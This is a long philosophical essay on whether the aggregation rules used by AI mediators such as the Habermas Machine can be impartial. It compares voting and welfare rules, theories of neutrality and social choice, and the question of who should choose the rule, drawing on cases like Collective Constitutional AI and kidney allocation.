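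Treating ballots equally also doesn't guarantee that a mediator predicts everyone's preferences equally well. If two participants swapped paragraphs, their predicted ballots would swap too, and the Schulze method would select the same statement from the same candidates. The agreement predictor could still be less accurate for one of them. Tessler and colleagues report that the 2,110 people who supplied the Habermas Machine's training data were reasonably representative of the UK, except that too few were over 65. They suggest combining preferences with methods that are less sensitive to outliers or errors. These methods would reduce the damage from a bad prediction, but they could also reduce the influence of a sincere dissenter, who is an outlier too.

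### Equal effects, compared with what?

Patten's 2012 *Liberal Neutrality* (a different article with the same main title) explains neutrality of effect. A policy violates this neutrality if, compared with a suitable baseline, it makes one view of the good life more successful than its rivals and no other policy makes up the difference. Success can mean having more followers or being easier to live by, a distinction Patten adapts from Joseph Raz, a leading critic of state neutrality. Almost every policy fails this test. Even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to keep their followers, and liberals don't think they owe those ways of life compensation.

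Whether S3 affects everyone equally depends on the baseline, so it is not a clear exception, even though everybody in the group of 100 rates it 6.

| S3 compared with | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's favorite statement | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| A random draw from S1 to S5 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| S1, if it is already the town's position | −4 | +3 | +6 |

Even with the first baseline, the effects are equal only because the generator happened to write S3. A rule that selected for equal ratings would do worse with other candidates. Given S2, which 85 people rate at least 7, and a statement that everyone rates 1, it would choose the second.

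The baseline also matters for the best-known fairness result about the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues report that people in the minority made up 29% of their group on average, and that the minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The revised statements favor the minority if the baseline is each side's share of the group, but they favor the majority if the baseline is an equal weight of 0.5 for each side, which a supporter of bridging might want.

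Effects on people's beliefs are uneven too. In the main experiments, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. After deliberation, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between such shifts and the side a group's statements leaned toward (p = 0.15), which is some evidence that bias in the language model didn't cause them.

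An opponent of easier asylum would be right to say that the assembly helped the other side. But if people change their minds when they hear good reasons, more of them will usually move one way than the other. Deliberation would be perfectly neutral in its effects only if these changes always cancelled out, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that. None of the objectives is neutral in this sense, but that isn't much of an objection to them.

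### What the rule is for

Rawls drew a similar conclusion about states. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable but kept neutrality of aim, which means that a state does not design its institutions to promote one moral or religious outlook. Patten separates two versions of this idea. A policy has a neutral aim if nobody adopted it to make a particular view more successful, and a neutral justification if the fundamental reason for it does not depend on judging the value of any particular view.

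Developers can easily give neutral reasons for most objectives. The Habermas Machine's developers wanted a method that would keep similar statements from splitting the vote, a reason unrelated to whether 16-year-olds should vote. Someone who prefers the average because everyone's satisfaction should count also has a neutral reason. A mayor who switches to the worst-off rule because it selects the text she likes does not, although an organizer with better motives might use the same rule. Impartiality in this sense depends on people's reasons for choosing a formula, so we can't judge it from the formula alone.

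Patten objects that the test is too easy to pass. Suppose legislators make the majority's church the official one to give the government more authority, without judging whether its teachings are true. Their aim and justification are neutral, but most people would say that the state has taken sides. Raz makes a related criticism. Similarly, a council could count cluster A's ratings double because A's members are the most likely to organize protests, without thinking that their opinions are any better. We could exclude this rule by also requiring equal treatment of persons, but the Schulze method, the average and the worst-off rule can all pass both tests.

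A critic might reply that the reasons are never completely neutral, since the case for majority rule rests on a contested idea of equality. Patten accepts this about his own theory but denies that it is a problem. In his example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. Its conduct toward Denmark and Norway is neutral even though its motive isn't. Likewise, even if every objective rests on a contested value, it does not follow that every objective is biased toward S1 or S2. An objective may still favor one side in a different dispute, between people who want each person to count equally and people who want each cluster to count equally.

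### Equal help for rival views

Patten proposes a third option, neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to help rival views equally but not to make them equally successful. A philanthropist can give two projects the same amount of money, or she can divide the money so that both do equally well. The first choice is neutral in this sense. In another of Patten's examples, a local authority lets any group book a public field for the team sport of its choice. Softball players benefit a great deal, but cricketers hardly benefit because there are too few of them for a game. Patten says the authority is still neutral, since both groups have the same right to the field.

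Under majority rule, members of cluster C are in the cricketers' position. They have the same ballot as everybody else, but there are only 15 of them. The Habermas Machine also gives each participant the same five minutes and 200-word limit. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI system could help people express their views before a deliberation. Offering this help to everyone on the same terms would be neutral treatment. Giving more of it to people who struggle to write would depart from neutrality to make their influence more equal, which many of us would think fairer.

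Patten recognizes that his view needs a measure of help that doesn't reduce to a measure of results. For mediators, there are too many such measures. The Schulze method gives each person one ranked ballot. Averaging scores gives a point the same value whoever awards it, and in a group of 100 a proportional veto gives each person 1% of the power to block. Ranking by the lowest approval rate in any cluster gives clusters equal weight. People who disagree about objectives often disagree about which of these things to distribute equally, so telling them to treat everyone's view equally won't resolve the dispute.

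The idea does help with some choices outside the formula. Patten describes three ways for a state to treat views equally, and each has a counterpart in mediation. The state can make general rules and otherwise stay out, as a mediator would if it published everyone's opinions without a group statement. It can provide services that nearly everyone uses, such as a fire brigade, and a mediator could similarly provide translation. Or it can provide something comparable for each view, as a town does when it builds squash courts and skating rinks as well as a skateboard park. A slate with a separate statement for each cluster resembles this last approach, but it isn't available when the group needs a single text.

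Patten also limits what neutrality demands. He treats it as a weighty reason that other reasons can override, and he holds that a state owes no neutrality to views that deny other people a fair chance to live by their own views. A mediator that excludes a statement insulting a minority from the vote would therefore not be partial in any sense he objects to, even though it treats the options unequally.

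### Seeming impartial

The evidence that people see the Habermas Machine as impartial is weaker than summaries of it suggest. Tessler and colleagues write in their abstract that participants rated its statements as more "unbiased" than those of human mediators, but the body of the article attributes this judgment to the 155 outside raters. These raters found the machine's statements less likely to represent their writer's individual opinion (p = 0.028). They judged nine qualities, so a single result of this strength could easily be due to chance.

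The raters also thought that the machine captured the majority's perspective better, and they saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. A statement can therefore hide its author's opinion and still favor the majority. The comparison also favored the machine, because the human mediator was a randomly chosen member of the group who might well have had an opinion on the question. More importantly, the raters compared a machine with people, not one rule with another, so their answers don't show whether S1 would look more impartial than S3.

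Perceived impartiality can still affect how people use a mediator. Tessler and colleagues (2026) give it as a reason for human facilitators to use the machine for first drafts. Sætra, in Communications of the ACM, calls it both a strength and a risk. One risk is that members of cluster C who trust the machine will not ask which rule was used to choose S1.

They might also misunderstand a claim that the system is free of bias. Drawing on the sociologist Mike Zajko, Palomo Hernández distinguishes bias in the narrow sense of inaccurate prediction from bias in the broader sense of any undesirable tendency. An agreement predictor that got every rating right would have no bias in the narrow sense, but the Schulze method, applied to its predictions, could still override the same 15 people on every question.

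### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem sometimes appears in arguments that no voting rule can be fair. It concerns methods that turn people's rankings into a single ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the five conditions that no such method can meet together when there are at least two people and three options:

- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
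- Ordering: it always produces a complete ranking without circles.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always determine the group's.

Head-to-head majority voting fails only the ordering condition, because majority preferences can run in a circle. Most familiar voting rules fail independence. In the group of 100, for example, the Borda count puts S2 ahead of S1 by 270 points to 250. If everybody moved S3 to the bottom of her ranking, S1 would win by 295 to 285, even though nobody had changed how she ranked S1 against S2.

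This is awkward but not favoritism, because moving a third statement could help S2 just as easily as S1, and the Borda count still treats all persons and options alike. Of Arrow's conditions, only non-dictatorship directly concerns partiality between people, and any rule that satisfies anonymity meets it. But if a rule fails independence, the winner depends on who controls the list of options. In an AI mediator the generator controls that list, so the theorem gives developers a reason to examine the generator closely.

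The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings contain too little information for good social decisions. Sen's reading fits the mathematics better, because the impossibility disappears once a method can use suitable comparisons between people's ratings. Harsanyi showed this for the utilitarian rule in a 1979 paper, which Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* quotes. The average and the worst-off rule both satisfy versions of all five conditions adapted to ratings, but one picks S2 and the other S3. Arrow's conditions therefore don't settle the choice between them, even if a mediator has ratings it can trust.

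### Choosing without knowing who you are

A more ambitious approach is to try to derive the rule itself from an impartial standpoint. We imagine someone choosing for the whole group behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member she will turn out to be. She can't favor herself, so whatever she chooses should be fair to everyone.

The economist John Harsanyi used this idea in the 1950s to defend utilitarianism. His chooser has an equal chance of being each person. In the group of 100, she therefore has a 55% chance of being in cluster A, 30% in B and 15% in C. Her expected rating for S2 is the group's average, 0.55 × 7 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.15 × 2 = 6.55, so she chooses S2 if she maximizes her expected utility.

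Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also took away the chooser's knowledge of the odds. The people in his "original position" select principles for society's basic institutions, and he thought they would compare options by their worst outcomes. He argued that this caution makes sense when people can't estimate probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. Applying the same reasoning to the five statements leads to S3.

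Harsanyi objected that nobody sensible makes decisions by looking only at the worst case. Suppose a New Yorker can keep a dull, badly paid job at home or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The plane might crash, so a person who compared only the worst outcomes would stay in New York. Rawls could reply that he never recommended this way of choosing for ordinary decisions. That is a good defense of Rawls, but it weakens the case for S3, because the sizes of the clusters are known and a member of C who has to put up with S2 on speed limits will be annoyed rather than ruined. Worst-case reasoning would be more convincing for a text about basic rights.

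A veil can also lead to majority rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Rae–Taylor theorem, which says that majority rule maximizes each person's expected utility if each is equally likely to prefer either of two options and gains 1 if her side wins and 0 if it loses. So someone who chose a rule before knowing the question, and expected everyone to have equal stakes, would have reason to choose majority rule. Majority rule selects S1 over S2.

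| What the chooser knows or assumes | Rule she chooses | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's ratings and an equal chance of being each person | Average | S2 |
| Everyone's ratings but not the odds, with reason to fear the worst | Worst-off rule | S3 |
| Not the question, but equal stakes and even odds of being on either side | Majority rule | S1 |

In all three cases the chooser cannot favor herself. The statements differ because each theorist makes different assumptions about what else she knows and how much risk she will accept. The welfare functions that Bakker and colleagues used can express intermediate attitudes to risk if α measures her aversion to risk instead of the group's aversion to inequality. She then chooses S2 at low values of α and S3 at high ones. Harsanyi would object that his utilities already include people's attitudes to risk, because he derived them from the gambles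 people would accept. Ratings from 0 to 10 don't come from gambles, so we can't tell whether they already fully include those attitudes.

The standpoint itself may not be neutral either. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Patten quotes, argued that Rawls's original position presupposes an individualistic view, on which the best a person can wish for is to pursue her own path without interference. Choosers who compare only how well S1 to S5 would suit them have a similar outlook. Their comparison leaves out the concern of a participant who wants the town to publish what is true, whether or not it suits her.

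### Who has the strongest complaint?

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from people who know who they are. Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, supposing that everyone wants to find principles for all to live by. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, Scanlon compares individuals' objections without adding them up. Many people's slight complaints therefore can't outweigh one person's serious complaint.

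If we treat lost rating points as complaints, this approach supports S3. A member of C would lose four points if the town chose S2 instead of S3, while nobody would lose more than two from the opposite choice. If the town chose S1 instead of S3, a member of C would lose six points, while a member of A would lose four from the opposite choice. Only S5 ties with S3, because somebody loses four points either way. But the losers would be left with a 2 under S5 and a 6 under S3, so the complaint against S5 seems stronger.

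However, Scanlon cares about the reasons behind a complaint, and a rating doesn't include them. A member of C may lose four points under S2 because it would put a busy road outside her child's school, or because she finds the statement badly written. The landlord who dislikes every version of rent control may lose more points than a tenant facing eviction. An agreement predictor that outputs one number cannot distinguish these cases, though a mediator could ask people to give their reasons in their critiques and let other participants respond.

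Scanlon's test also applies to principles for general use, not to single decisions. A member of a permanent minority can object to majority rule because she will always lose, while everyone else can object to the worst-off rule because one stubborn person could dictate every text. An organizer would have to judge which objection is more serious, and reasonable people may disagree. Considering objections improves the argument between supporters of different rules, but it doesn't give them a rule they must all accept.

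### Combining the rules

Someone who isn't sure which rule is right might try to combine several. Philosophers discuss this as moral uncertainty. One proposal treats each moral theory as a voter. The theories' rankings then take the place of people's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow's theorem has been applied to this case too.

If we compromise between theories by giving each rule a vote, the result depends on which rules we include and on whether two similar rules deserve one vote or two. Suppose the Schulze method, the average and the worst-off rule each get one vote. S2 beats S1 by two votes to one, because the average and the worst-off rule both rank it higher. It also beats S3 by two to one, with the votes of the Schulze method and the average. But suppose we count ratings of 6 or higher as approvals and add two more rules, the number of approvals and the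 lowest approval rate in any cluster. Both put S3 first, so S3 then beats S2 by three to two.

We could instead give each rule a weight and add up the scores. If we use only the average and the lowest rating, S2 scores 6.55 and 2, and S3 scores 6 on both. S2 wins only if the average gets more than 88% of the weight, because S2's lead on the average is small and its deficit on the lowest rating is large. If we rescale the scores so that each rule gives its best statement 1 and its worst 0, that threshold falls to 80%. Someone with 85% confidence in the average would therefore choose S3 by the first method and S2 by the second.

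Mixing theories makes sense for a person who is unsure which is right, since relying only on her favorite could lead to a serious mistake. But it is no more impartial than choosing one rule. Supporters of majority rule and supporters of the worst-off rule will want different weights, and an organizer who splits the weights equally has still taken a position.

### Side by side

A mediator could leave the choice open by publishing S1, S2 and S3 together, each with a note on the rule that selected it. If all the rules selected the same statement, readers would learn that the dispute over rules made no difference in this case. If the rules selected different statements, readers would see how the choice of rule changed the result, and a council could no longer present S1 as the only possible statement of the town's views.

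If the town still needs one text, somebody has to choose from the three. If the participants choose, they need a rule for combining their votes, which brings back the original dispute. If the council chooses, it can pick the text it wanted all along and cite whichever rule supports it. Dong and colleagues' rules also leave the final choice to a later decision, but they reduce this problem by requiring every option they let through to be defensible on its own.

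Which rules are displayed also influences readers. A display of the five rules applied to the statements above would show S3 three times, and readers might mistake this for a consensus among independent methods. A better display would group similar rules and explain how they differ. The display is most useful where nobody has to make a choice, for instance as background for a public debate.

### Justifiable to everyone, applied alike to everyone

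Supporters of an AI mediator could best defend its objective as impartial by arguing that a rule is impartial if the organizers can justify it to every participant and apply it to all of them in the same way. The rule wouldn't have to affect everyone equally or be chosen from no particular point of view. For comparison, in one country children inherit equal shares of a parent's property, and in another the parent decides by will. Judges in both countries can be impartial, although the same family would get different results from them. A judge is partial if she bends the law for a friend, but she isn't partial just because other laws are possible.

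Some philosophers understand liberal neutrality in a similar way. *A political liberal interpretation of liberal neutrality* (a 2012 essay on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians) equates neutrality with public justification. On this view, a state is neutral when it coerces people only if they have sufficient reasons of their own to comply, so a neutral law can have unequal effects. A group statement usually coerces nobody, so its justification can probably be less demanding than a law's.

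On this view, reasonable disagreement about rules doesn't make each rule biased. A voter who would prefer proportional representation can lose a plurality election and still accept that the officials treated her fairly. Likewise, a member of cluster B might think the average is a better rule than the Schulze method but regard both as acceptable ways to settle the town's position. She needs a sufficient reason to go along with the rule, even if she would prefer another.

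One condition of the defense is that the council must choose the rule without knowing which statement will win. If it sees the ratings first and picks the Schulze method to get S1, it applies the same formula to everybody but has chosen that formula to benefit cluster A. Fixing the rule in advance would prevent this, but this would be less effective if everyone already knew how the town was divided, because the council could then predict who would benefit.

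Another condition is that every participant actually has sufficient reason to accept the rule. A member of C may have such a reason on a single question but lose it if the same 55 people win every time. Counting her ballot correctly is then no longer enough to make the Schulze method impartial toward her. Whether a rule is impartial can therefore depend on the group and how often the group uses it.

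Participants must also be able to check the justification. Dong and colleagues require that whenever their rules exclude an option, somebody can identify the voters or rival options responsible. If a proportional veto excluded S1, for example, the council could tell cluster A that clusters B and C had blocked it because they all preferred three of the other four candidates. This is a better explanation than a low score, provided that B and C confirm the preferences the predictor attributed to them.

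If a council meets these conditions, a rule can be impartial, and more than one rule may qualify in the same town. Impartiality still excludes double votes for cluster A and formulas picked for their results, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining rules to use, and those rules may select S1, S2 or S3. A council that publishes S1 therefore can't tell the members of C that impartiality required it. It can give them its reasons for the rule, show that it adopted the rule before anyone had rated a statement, and say truthfully that it would have counted the same way if C had been the cluster with 55 people.

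## Who is entitled to choose the objective

A town may have several impartial rules that select different statements, so somebody has to choose between them. If nobody does, the software may. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models a small version of this problem, in which two people rate five options and want a single recommendation. In one case, they rated one option 1 and 9 and another 4 and 4. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the less satisfied person. When the users left the method to the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended the first and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended the second.

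Each model was given 1,200 conflicts of this kind, half with random ratings and half with real ratings of films. When the request did not mention who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended an option in 93 to 98% of cases. When the users said they wanted to decide this themselves, the models made a recommendation only once in 3,600 responses. In nearly all the others, they explained which method led to which option and asked the users to choose. When the users left the decision to the models, the models always recommended something but did not apply a common standard. With the film ratings, Claude chose the option with the highest total in 41% of cases and Qwen in 86%. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use.

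Du's tasks are much simpler than a political dispute. Still, a council that uses a chatbot to write a statement everyone can support has probably left the choice of rule to the model, perhaps without noticing. The council could easily set the model to prompt for a rule first, but it would still have to decide who should answer.

### Five claimants

Developers can claim the right to choose the objective on the grounds that they best understand what a rule will do. The Habermas Machine's developers preferred rankings to welfare functions partly because people can gain by exaggerating their ratings, a problem that few participants would have foreseen. But the philosopher David Estlund points out that even if someone knows better than the rest of us, we can still ask what makes her the boss. A structural engineer can tell a town which bridges will stand, for example, but her expertise doesn't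 entitle her to decide where the town needs one.

Technical work can sometimes be separated quite cleanly from the choice of aims. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows how to start from limits that a planner sets, such as a maximum harm to any individual or group, and derive a way to train a system that maximizes total welfare within those limits. The planner needs no engineering skill, and the engineers don't have to decide how much harm is acceptable. The method requires that a weighted sum of fixed features can represent each person's preferences. This is plausible when people compare kidney patients by age and time on the waiting list, but less so when they compare paragraphs about speed limits. With free text, developers will probably keep some influence over the aims, even if they don't want it.

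The council that commissions the process has a mandate, since voters elected it and can remove it. It also knows whether it needs one text or a survey of opinion, but it is often a party to the dispute. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) describes the European Citizens' Panels, in which the organizers' team pooled the groups' proposals and drew up the set for the final vote. Oleart and Palomo Hernández observed the 2023 panel on virtual worlds and found its recommendations very business-friendly. This doesn't prove that anyone steered the panel, but organizers in that position could. A council that wants S1 has the same opportunity to steer the result when it picks a rule.

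Participants have a claim because the council will attribute the statement to them. They could choose in the way Du's models offered, by looking at what each rule tends to produce and saying which they prefer. The best objection is that their choice also affects people who did not take part. If the council treats 100 participants as a sample of the town, the other residents never gave them the power to decide how to count opinions, just as a jury has no power to decide whether its verdict must be unanimous.

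Everyone affected has a claim to choose the objective because they have to live with the result. Tessler and colleagues note that a deliberation on public policy may affect far more people than take part in it. Palomo Hernández argues that decisions about the design of political technology should reflect the needs of the groups it affects, whether or not they use it, and that a democracy should make these decisions politically. The principle is attractive, but somebody has to decide who is affected.

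Legislatures and courts have the authority to settle disagreements that people cannot resolve by argument, and they can fix a rule for all towns before a particular dispute begins. But legislators may write rules that favor themselves, as American state legislatures do when they draw electoral districts to suit the majority party. Courts can stop some of this. In 1964 the US Supreme Court required state legislative districts to have roughly equal populations, but in 2019 it declined to rule on districts drawn for party advantage, because most of the justices saw no workable legal standard of fairness. A court could probably strike down a rule that counted cluster A's ratings double, but it would have much more trouble choosing between the Schulze method and the average.

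*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set guardrails for AI. This suggests whose choice people would accept, but public trust doesn't entitle experts to set a town's rule.

Who has the best claim to choose the objective depends on how the statement is used. If it represents only the people who took part, as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' demands did, the participants' claim seems strongest. If a council adopts it as the town's position, an elected body has the better claim, because residents who did not take part can at least hold it to account. In both cases, the developers' knowledge entitles them only to advise.

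### Who is included

The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that democratic theorists had neglected the question of how to decide who makes up "the people". Philosophers now call this the boundary problem. A vote cannot solve it, because someone first has to decide who may vote.

Who is counted can change the result under both majority rule and averaging. Suppose the town has to choose between S1, S2 and S3, and 30 people from a neighboring village, who drive through the town every day, rate the statements as cluster C does. If only the 100 residents count, majority rule selects S1 and the average selects S2. If the villagers count as well, majority rule selects S2, which beats S1 by 75 to 55 and S3 by 85 to 45. The average selects S3, with 6.0 against 5.5 for S2.

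The town could hold a majority vote on whether to include the villagers, but the result would depend on whether the villagers could vote. Cluster A wants to keep them out because it would lose S1 if they were included. If only residents vote, they exclude the villagers by 55 to 45. If the villagers vote too, the result is 75 to 55 for including them.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin examined the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be included in making it. He pointed out that who is affected depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who is in the group. The town's decision may hardly affect the villagers if it keeps its present speed limits, but will affect them a great deal if it closes the main road. To avoid this circle, Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepts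 that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, and takes that as a reason to seriously consider global democracy or limits on what a group may do to outsiders.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that digital deliberation can narrow the gap between those who take part and those affected, because it can handle very large groups. A mediator could easily read 30 more opinions, but that doesn't settle whether the villagers should have the same say as residents, who also pay for the road. In practice, the town would use its legal boundary. That boundary came from history rather than a fair vote, but the villagers can at least see it and argue for an exception.

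### Rules that choose themselves

Suppose the council leaves the villagers out and lets the 100 residents choose the rule. If the residents care only about the present question, they will rate each rule exactly as they rate the statement it selects.

| Rule | Statement | Cluster A (55 people) | Cluster B (30 people) | Cluster C (15 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | S1 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
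| Average | S2 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Worst-off rule | S3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A vote on rules repeats the vote on statements, and each rule selects itself. In a majority vote, cluster A's 55 votes elect majority rule. If the residents rate the rules and average the ratings, the averaging rule wins with 6.55. If they compare the lowest rating each rule receives, the worst-off rule wins with 6. Voting on how to choose the rule doesn't help, because people would rate the options in the same way again, however many levels the group added.

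In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose judging rules by their consistency instead of by who benefits. They divide the voters at random into two groups, apply each rule to both, and pick the rule with the smallest expected difference between the two results. The idea draws on peer review experiments at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. In each experiment, in 2014 and 2021, two panels assessed the same papers and disagreed on more than half of the accepted ones, which many people took as a sign that the process was arbitrary. Berker and colleagues add that a fixed method for picking rules would stop an incumbent from changing the rules to win.

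We can try this on the group of 100 by splitting it into random halves and checking whether a rule selects the same statement in both. Majority rule selects S1 in both halves about 58% of the time, because cluster A often falls short of a majority in one of them. The average selects the same statement in both halves only about 29% of the time, because S2's lead over S1 is so small. The worst-off rule selects S3 practically every time, so it is the most consistent of the three.

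One person's rating could change this result. If one member of cluster A rated S3 at 1, the half that included her would reject S3 under the worst-off rule, and the other half would select it. The two halves would then almost never select the same statement under that rule. Majority rule would become the most consistent of the three and would therefore be applied to everyone.

Consistency also can't be the only test, because a rule that always selected S1 would be consistent. Berker and colleagues therefore consider only rules that treat all voters and all options alike. Somebody still has to choose the acceptable rules and decide how to measure disagreement. Their method makes sense for peer review, where two competent panels should mostly agree about the same papers. It is less clear why a divided town should prefer a rule just because another sample of residents would have produced the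 same text.

### Choosing for questions nobody has seen

People are less able to pick a rule for its result if they don't know what the questions will be. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor studied this case in 1969. For example, a group of five might expect to vote on many proposals for change. On each proposal, every member is equally likely to be for or against, independently of the others, and cares equally about winning. A member wants the rule that will put her on the winning side most often.

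Under majority rule, a member who wants a change needs at least two of the other four to agree with her. The chance of this is 11 in 16. If a change requires four votes, she needs three of the others, and her chance drops to 5 in 16. She is more likely to block a change she opposes, but this does not make up for the loss.

| Votes needed for a change | Chance of winning if she wants it | Chance of winning if she opposes it | Average |
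|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 4 of 5 | 31% | 94% | 63% |
| 5 of 5 | 6% | 100% | 53% |

The Rae–Taylor theorem generalizes this result. All five, including those who will later lose, could therefore agree on majority rule in advance. This is a big improvement on a choice in which each rule wins when it is used to pick the rule.

The agreement depends on members not knowing who their allies will be. Suppose instead that clusters A, B and C always vote as blocs, each equally likely to be for or against a proposal. Under majority rule, A always wins, while B and C each win only when they agree with A, which is half the time. If the group instead drew one person at random and followed her vote, members of C would win 57.5% of the time, because their own bloc would be drawn in 15% of cases and they would agree with the drawn bloc in half of the rest. A member of C who knows her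 cluster therefore does better under the lottery, but someone who doesn't know her cluster does better under majority rule, with an average chance of winning of 77.5% against about 71% for the lottery.

It is therefore not enough that people don't know what they will vote on, because in a town with stable blocs they can still predict who will benefit from a rule. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no votes with equal stakes, so it gives no basis for choosing among rules for ranking sixteen candidate statements.

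In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could defeat it in a vote held under the rule itself. Suppose 60 of 100 people expect to oppose most future changes and would like a change to require 67 votes instead of 51. Majority rule is not self-stable in this group, because the 60 can vote to replace it. The 67-vote rule is self-stable because replacing it takes 67 votes, so the other 40 can't repeal it and the 60 can't make it stricter.

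A self-stable rule is not necessarily a good one, because a demanding rule can survive simply by being hard to repeal. If 20 of the 60 later changed their minds and joined the 40 in wanting majority rule back, the reformers would have 60 votes, seven short of the 67 they needed. Barberà and Jackson also consider constitutions with one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule. Many real constitutions require a larger majority for amendments than for laws. A town could likewise let the Schulze method select its statements but require two thirds of the council to replace the method. This would make it harder for a narrow majority to switch rules for the sake of one text, but also harder for cluster C to get rid of a rule under which it always loses.

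### Where the regress stops

If a rule were legitimate only when people had chosen it under an earlier legitimate rule, no rule would be legitimate, because the first rule had no earlier one behind it. Countries have adopted constitutions despite this problem. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, amendments needed the agreement of all thirteen states. The present US Constitution instead took effect under a rule in its own text, which required only nine states to ratify it and applied it only among those that did.

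The Constitution's authority today doesn't depend on whether it was properly adopted. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that every legal system rests on a rule that officials accept in practice and that no higher law makes valid. This explains why the chain of rules authorizing other rules ends, but acceptance alone cannot make a rule legitimate, since people may accept a bad rule out of habit or fear. For the rule to be legitimate, they also need a real chance to challenge and change it.

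The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson build this condition into their account of deliberative democracy. They treat all principles, including their own, as provisional and open to revision through further deliberation. They allow a group to vote, bargain or leave a matter to officials, provided that people can at some point deliberate about whether this is justified. A mediator's rule could meet the same condition. Before the first question, organizers could explain the rule and a few alternatives and hear objections. After ten or twenty questions, the group could look at who had won and lost under the rule and reconsider it.

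Thompson also wrote about a case in which citizens did deliberate about a voting rule. In 2004, British Columbia gave 160 people, chosen largely at random, most of a year to study the province's electoral system. They recommended replacing plurality voting with a form of proportional representation. Thompson approved of giving citizens this role, because politicians who have won under one system have an interest in keeping it. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported the citizens' assembly's proposal, but it failed because the provincial government had decided that adopting it would require 60%.

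The regress is therefore not vicious, though who holds power at the next level up still matters. A more basic problem for AI mediators is that participants may not know that anybody chose a rule, so we can't treat their silence as acceptance of one.

### How four systems got their rules

DeepMind's researchers chose the Schulze method as the voting rule for the Habermas Machine. Participants voted on statements but not on the rule itself. This seems acceptable in a research experiment, where nobody else is bound by the text. Tessler and colleagues ask who should be responsible for training and deploying such a system for real use, but leave the question open.

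Community Notes affects many more people. X sets the scoring formula and the threshold for showing a note. Outside researchers can find weaknesses in the published code, but they can't make X fix them.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave the public a larger role in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles for their behavior. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to help write an alternative. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals, casting more than 38,000 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

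The voters fell into two clusters, and the researchers then ranked the statements by Polis's group-aware consensus, which multiplies a statement's approval rates across clusters. They went down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest-ranked statements they included scored about 0.72, which a statement reaches with 85% approval in both clusters. The new constitution shared about half of its concepts with Anthropic's but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on the new constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

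Huang and colleagues present the method as one approach to a fair process, because every participant was equally able to express views and vote. The participants were equal to one another in this respect, but they had no say in the product formula, the cutoff or the moderation criteria. The researchers matched the length of Anthropic's constitution to make training more likely to succeed and the two models easier to compare. These are good engineering reasons, but a shorter list would have left out principles that the public supported. The moderators also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't do this. A participant might have wanted the proposal on record anyway, as advice for future models.

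Huang and colleagues list the points at which they had to use their own judgment, and they published the votes so that others can apply a different rule. They also admit that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, a constitution is the product of combining people's preferences "one level up", and someone still has to use discretion when its principles conflict. Du's results suggest that different models would resolve these conflicts differently.

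People argued about the rule itself in the American system for allocating donated kidneys. According to Tessler and colleagues, the system of the early 2000s weighed time on the waiting list and the additional years of life a recipient could expect. Critics asked whether it discriminated against the elderly, ignored differences in medical urgency, or treated demographic groups unfairly. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, a new formula with ten variables won wide praise from doctors and patient groups.

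Here the law also assigned the choice. Congress provided for a national transplant network in 1984, and federal regulations make the network's board responsible for allocation policies and require it to invite comments. The public therefore did not choose the formula, but it knew who would, and it could object to specific terms before the board decided. (People who would need a kidney years later mostly didn't know that they had a stake, so the consultation could not reach everyone affected.)

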